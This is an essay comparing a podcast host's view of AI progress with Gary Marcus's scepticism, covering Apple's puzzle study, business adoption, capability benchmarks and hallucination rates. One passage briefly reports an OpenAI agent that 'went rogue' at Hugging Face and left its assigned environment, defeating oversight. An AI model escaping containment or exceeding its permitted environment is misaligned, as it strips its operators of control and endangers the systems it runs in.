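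Apple's River Crossing result holds up only in part. The scores for six or more pairs are worthless because those crossings are impossible. The finding that models fail as early as three pairs holds for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but not for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The finding that standard models do better on small puzzles and reasoning models do better on medium ones largely holds, because neither the token budget nor the impossible crossings affected puzzles of those sizes.

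The observation that effort declines holds up, though the decline is strongest in o3-mini and weaker in Claude. Apple's suggestion of "fundamental barriers" to general reasoning has the least support, because accumulated error explains much of the Tower of Hanoi collapse and a newer model solved the short River Crossing puzzle that Claude had failed.

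## How does Whittemore weigh sceptics such as Gary Marcus?

Whittemore mostly treats doubt about AI as a passing mood, and answers it with evidence that companies are using the tools and profiting from them. The show notes for the episodes discussed below never mention Marcus and contain no direct answer to his most practical claim, that businesses can't rely on language models for complex problems. By late 2025, though, Whittemore was giving companies advice close to that claim. The models have since improved far more than Marcus's talk of diminishing returns suggested, but some of the best still often guess when they lack an answer.

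### Marcus's case against language models

Marcus's main argument is much older than Apple's paper. Since 1998 he has argued that neural networks, the kind of program behind every language model, cope with cases that resemble their training data but tend to break down on cases that don't. He gives a simple example in *When billion-dollar AIs break down over puzzles a child can do*, a Guardian article of 10 June 2025. He once trained a network on a very basic equation using only even numbers. It could then solve the equation for even numbers it had never seen, but not when the answer was odd. In a 1999 experiment, he found that seven-month-old infants could extrapolate in a way the standard networks of the time could not.

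Developers first hoped that bigger models would overcome this weakness, and later that longer reasoning traces would. Marcus read Apple's results as bad news for both hopes. He also credited Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, who had already reported similar failures in OpenAI's o1. Kambhampati had found that a model's trace doesn't always match what the model does, and that a trace can look correct and still end in a wrong answer.

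The argument fits River Crossing, which may be rare in training text, better than the familiar Tower of Hanoi. Marcus could reply that the method for solving Tower of Hanoi is common but written-out lists of 255 moves are rare. That may be right, but the argument can't be proved wrong if a critic decides that a task was unfamiliar only after a model fails at it. It is much more useful when someone can say in advance which tasks are new to a model.

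Second, Marcus argues that language models are no substitute for conventional algorithms on well-specified problems. Herb Simon, one of the founders of AI, solved the Tower of Hanoi by computer in 1957. Chess programs, databases and specialised protein-folding systems also outperform language models at the tasks they were built for. This is good advice for a company running its payroll. It is less useful for drafting a reply to a contract dispute, because no conventional program does that and the realistic alternative to a language model is a person.

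Marcus also responds to comparisons with people, saying that humans often fail at such puzzles because they run out of memory, which shouldn't be a problem for a system with gigabytes of it. But those gigabytes mostly hold what the model learned in training. The model has to keep track of the disks' current positions in the text it is writing, where one mistake can lead to more.

### The claim about business

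Marcus concludes from these points that a company "can't simply drop o3 or Claude into some complex problem" and expect reliable work. He warns that success in an easy trial can mislead a buyer. He still expects the models to remain in use for at least a decade, especially for coding, brainstorming and writing, with people checking the output.

This meets Whittemore on his own ground, since whether a tool gets a complex job right every time is a question about capabilities.

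But the claim is modest, and a similar one appeared on Whittemore's podcast six months later. In December 2025, The AI Daily Brief discussed a report on technology trends by the consulting firm Deloitte. According to the show notes, real value "doesn't come from dropping chatbots or agents onto old workflows", and companies have to redesign how they work. The biggest obstacles listed in the notes are old computer systems, unprepared data and weak governance, and there is also a mention of companies stuck in pilot projects. This is Whittemore's clearest concession to people who doubted that the tools would work as delivered.

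Whittemore and Marcus agree that a company can't just add a model to its existing processes, but they disagree about why. Marcus blames the model, whereas Whittemore, in the Deloitte episode, blames the company around it. If the company is the main obstacle, a firm that has rebuilt its processes should be able to let AI agents work with less and less supervision. If the model is the obstacle, the firm will still need a person or program to check the output, even once the project is running smoothly. A firm could find out which is true of its own work by recording how often the agents make mistakes before and after the redesign, but neither man offers such figures.

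### How Whittemore answers doubters

Whittemore returned to the dispute over reasoning in the episode after the one on Apple. Its headlines included "ongoing arguments about the limits of AI reasoning and intelligence", but the main story was OpenAI's new o3 Pro model and an 80% price cut for the older o3. Two episodes later, in "Why Your Company Needs to Move Faster on AI", Whittemore argued that AI was moving faster and would change more than people thought. If he was right, a company that waited for researchers to settle what reasoning is would be worse off for waiting. He also claimed that the next one or two years would decide the winners of the decade, but the show notes don't provide enough support for this. Early adopters gain experience, but they also spend money building around weak models that better ones soon replace.

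The notes for these episodes don't mention Apple's October 2024 paper on mathematical reasoning, a favourite of sceptics, or the disappointment over OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025. Whittemore may have discussed both on other days, since the show is daily. GPT-5 gave sceptics one of their best moments. Wilkins wrote in *Scientists Are Getting Seriously Worried That We've Already Hit Peak AI* that its release had landed with "a wet thud", and cited Marcus in support of the view that AI no longer seemed to be getting much better.

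By December 2025, Whittemore had turned to financial doubts about AI. The show notes mention a "boom-versus-bubble debate" to come in 2026, and he had three kinds of evidence for the boom. Reports from OpenAI and the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures showed that companies were adopting AI quickly, above all for coding, and embedding reasoning models more deeply in their work. A study of more than 100 trillion tokens of real use, by the model marketplace OpenRouter and the investment firm a16z, found that the use of reasoning models had surged. The first results of the AI ROI Benchmarking Study, which he presented on the show, covered more than 1,200 respondents and 5,000 uses of AI. Of the organisations studied, 82% reported a positive return and 37% a significant or transformational one.

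The OpenRouter study is the most relevant to Apple's paper. Reasoning models cost more to use, so a surge in their use suggests that many developers find the extra text worth the money. It doesn't show how often the answers were right. The survey covers results, which makes it better evidence than KPMG's count of deployments. But respondents were judging their own organisations' projects, and an organisation can earn a good return from a tool that makes frequent mistakes, as long as its staff catch them. That is roughly the use Marcus predicted. Whittemore's episode also compared agents with assisted AI, where a person stays involved in the work. Separate error rates for the two would be better evidence about Marcus's claim than the 82% is.

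The bubble came up again on 23 July 2026, in The AI Daily Brief's *A Field Guide to AI Market Freakouts* (2026). Investors were worried about Kimi K3, a cheap model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and about allegations that Moonshot had trained it on the output of Anthropic's Claude. According to a podcast site's summary of the episode, which is weaker evidence than the show's own notes, Whittemore thought the recurring fears included AI companies financing one another in a circle, revenue too small to justify the spending, and models that stop improving. He also argued, according to the summary, that these panics help by stopping a runaway bubble from forming.

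That is a clever argument about markets, and it makes sceptics useful whether or not they are right. But it's a poor answer to the fear that performance has plateaued, because that is a factual question about the models. Past false alarms are a reason to be suspicious of the next alarm, but they don't show that it's wrong.

### From urgency to constraints

Whittemore's tone changed between 2025 and 2026. In June 2025 he was telling companies that they underestimated AI. The AI Daily Brief's *Beating the AI Doom Cycle*, from 2026, was aimed at least as much at people who overestimated it. It describes an emotional arc from scepticism through mania and panic about jobs to a more grounded view of how AI is spreading. Its examples include layoffs at Meta, token prices and the difficulties companies face in adopting AI. According to the notes, the best conversation begins when panic gives way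 to "specificity, constraints, and agency".

This position is more careful than "move faster", and it is compatible with much of what Marcus says about business. But it also treats scepticism as a stage people go through before they come to their senses. Some sceptics do change their minds that way. The podcast host Rob Wiblin recounts that the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and two months later said they were "rocking the profession". Wiblin reviewed the evidence of acceleration and found it impressive but less decisive than it looked, partly because models still struggled with complex, real-world tasks. Neither man's view was just a mood, and calling it one wouldn't help a listener judge which of them was right.

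Whittemore does give time to people who expect slower change. In the episode "Can AI Be Normal and Transformative at the Same Time?", he covered a joint project by two groups with very different expectations. One had written *AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely rapid progress, and the other *AI as Normal Technology*, an argument that AI will spread gradually, as earlier technologies did. He discussed 12 areas where the groups agreed. They disagree mainly about speed and consequences, which is easier to reconcile with his outlook than Marcus's claim that language models are the wrong route.

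His later concessions are about cost and control. On 2 September 2026 he called Anthropic's Fable 5.1 the new state of the art, but said that because of its heavy token use and tight limits, the real question was where it belonged among a person's other models. A week earlier, Whittemore had examined how an OpenAI agent went rogue at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He asked why oversight had failed, and argued that safeguards should be based on observed problems rather than imagined futures.

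Marcus had warned in June 2025 that nobody would achieve safe AI without reliability. The incident partly supports him, since a company can't rely on an agent that leaves its assigned environment. But it doesn't support his explanation of why models fail, because an agent that escapes containment is quite capable, and the problem is how it uses that ability.

### Has progress slowed?

In February 2025, well before Apple's paper, Marcus wrote in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* that "pure scaling", or making models bigger and training them on more data, had failed to produce AGI. He told Hoffmann in the interview *'Not on the Best Path'* that language models had reached a "point of diminishing returns".

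Two tests from the following period are strong evidence against a general slowdown. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% thirteen months later, in November 2026, which is about sixteen times the earlier rate.

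This test suits Whittemore's argument because it measures finished work and ignores how the agent produced it. It also counts correct results, which adoption figures have been criticised for not doing. But an agent that succeeds on 41 of 100 projects fails on 59, and somebody has to find out which ones. A client can't tell from the score whether the failures are easy to spot. Scores also vary by model. Anthropic's table gives about 21% for Claude Opus 5.5, the model the company recommends for most coding and office work, and about the same for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

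ARC-AGI-3 is closer to Marcus's argument about unfamiliar problems. It puts a model into interactive environments where it has to work out what to do. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that when it launched the test in March 2026, people could solve all the environments and leading models scored under 1%. Eight months later, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79% on the standard set-up.

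A model that could only repeat what it had memorised would do poorly on such a test, so the result is a serious problem for the strong version of Marcus's case. It is less decisive against the weaker version, because once the test was public, developers could train models on similar environments, and new environments would then be less unfamiliar to them. The environments are also far smaller than a company, which has half-documented systems and exceptions to every rule.

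Marcus gave another reply at a software conference in 2026. Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson* (2026) summarises his view that language models won't reach AGI without symbolic methods, meaning explicit rules and conventional programs. He argued that AI companies had quietly begun to add these methods, for instance in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, while still saying in public that scaling would be enough. On this view, the gains of 2026 don't refute him, because they didn't come from scaling alone.

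He has some support here. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3's standard set-up but 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The set-up around a model can therefore matter a great deal, although the two scores don't show whether symbolic methods made the difference. The reply also has a drawback, because if any model that runs code counts as partly symbolic, Marcus's prediction about pure language models may apply to almost nothing that companies now buy.

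Whittemore's distinction between semantics and capabilities works better here than it did against Apple's paper. A firm choosing an agent needs to know whether the whole system does the job, and has little reason to care which part makes it work. His advice had already moved towards the whole system. On 31 August 2026 he told companies to develop strategies for "internally controlled harnesses". A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and tasks.

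### Have the models become reliable?

AI models have become more capable without becoming reliable at admitting when they don't know an answer. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this with a test of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of the questions a model fails to answer correctly where it gives a wrong answer instead of saying that it doesn't know. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), the firm reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for its Gemini 4 Argon.

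The first two figures support Marcus's warning. Astra is among the most capable models in the world, and it still guesses more often than not when it lacks the answer. A company that judged it by its best work could easily trust it too much. But Marcus went further in the Guardian, saying we can never fully trust generative AI because its outputs are "just too hit-or-miss". The gap between 59% and 4% suggests that this unreliability isn't a fixed property of the technology. Developers can evidently build models that guess much less, and buyers can choose them.

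The rate is easy to misread because it leaves out the questions a model gets right. Suppose one model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and guesses on 59% of the rest, giving about 12 wrong answers and declining about 8 times. Another answers only 60 correctly but guesses on 11% of the rest, giving about 4 wrong answers and declining about 36 times. The first model is more useful to somebody who will check every answer anyway, while the second is safer where nobody checks, provided a person can pick up the questions it declines.

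AA-Omniscience also tests knowledge of facts, whereas Apple's puzzles and most office procedures require a model to carry out many steps correctly. A model that admits it doesn't know a date may still make a mistake halfway through a long task without noticing. The test therefore can't settle Marcus's claim about complex problems. The Remote Labor Index can't settle it either, because it counts successes across different projects. Neither measures how often an agent gets the same long job right when a company assigns it every day.
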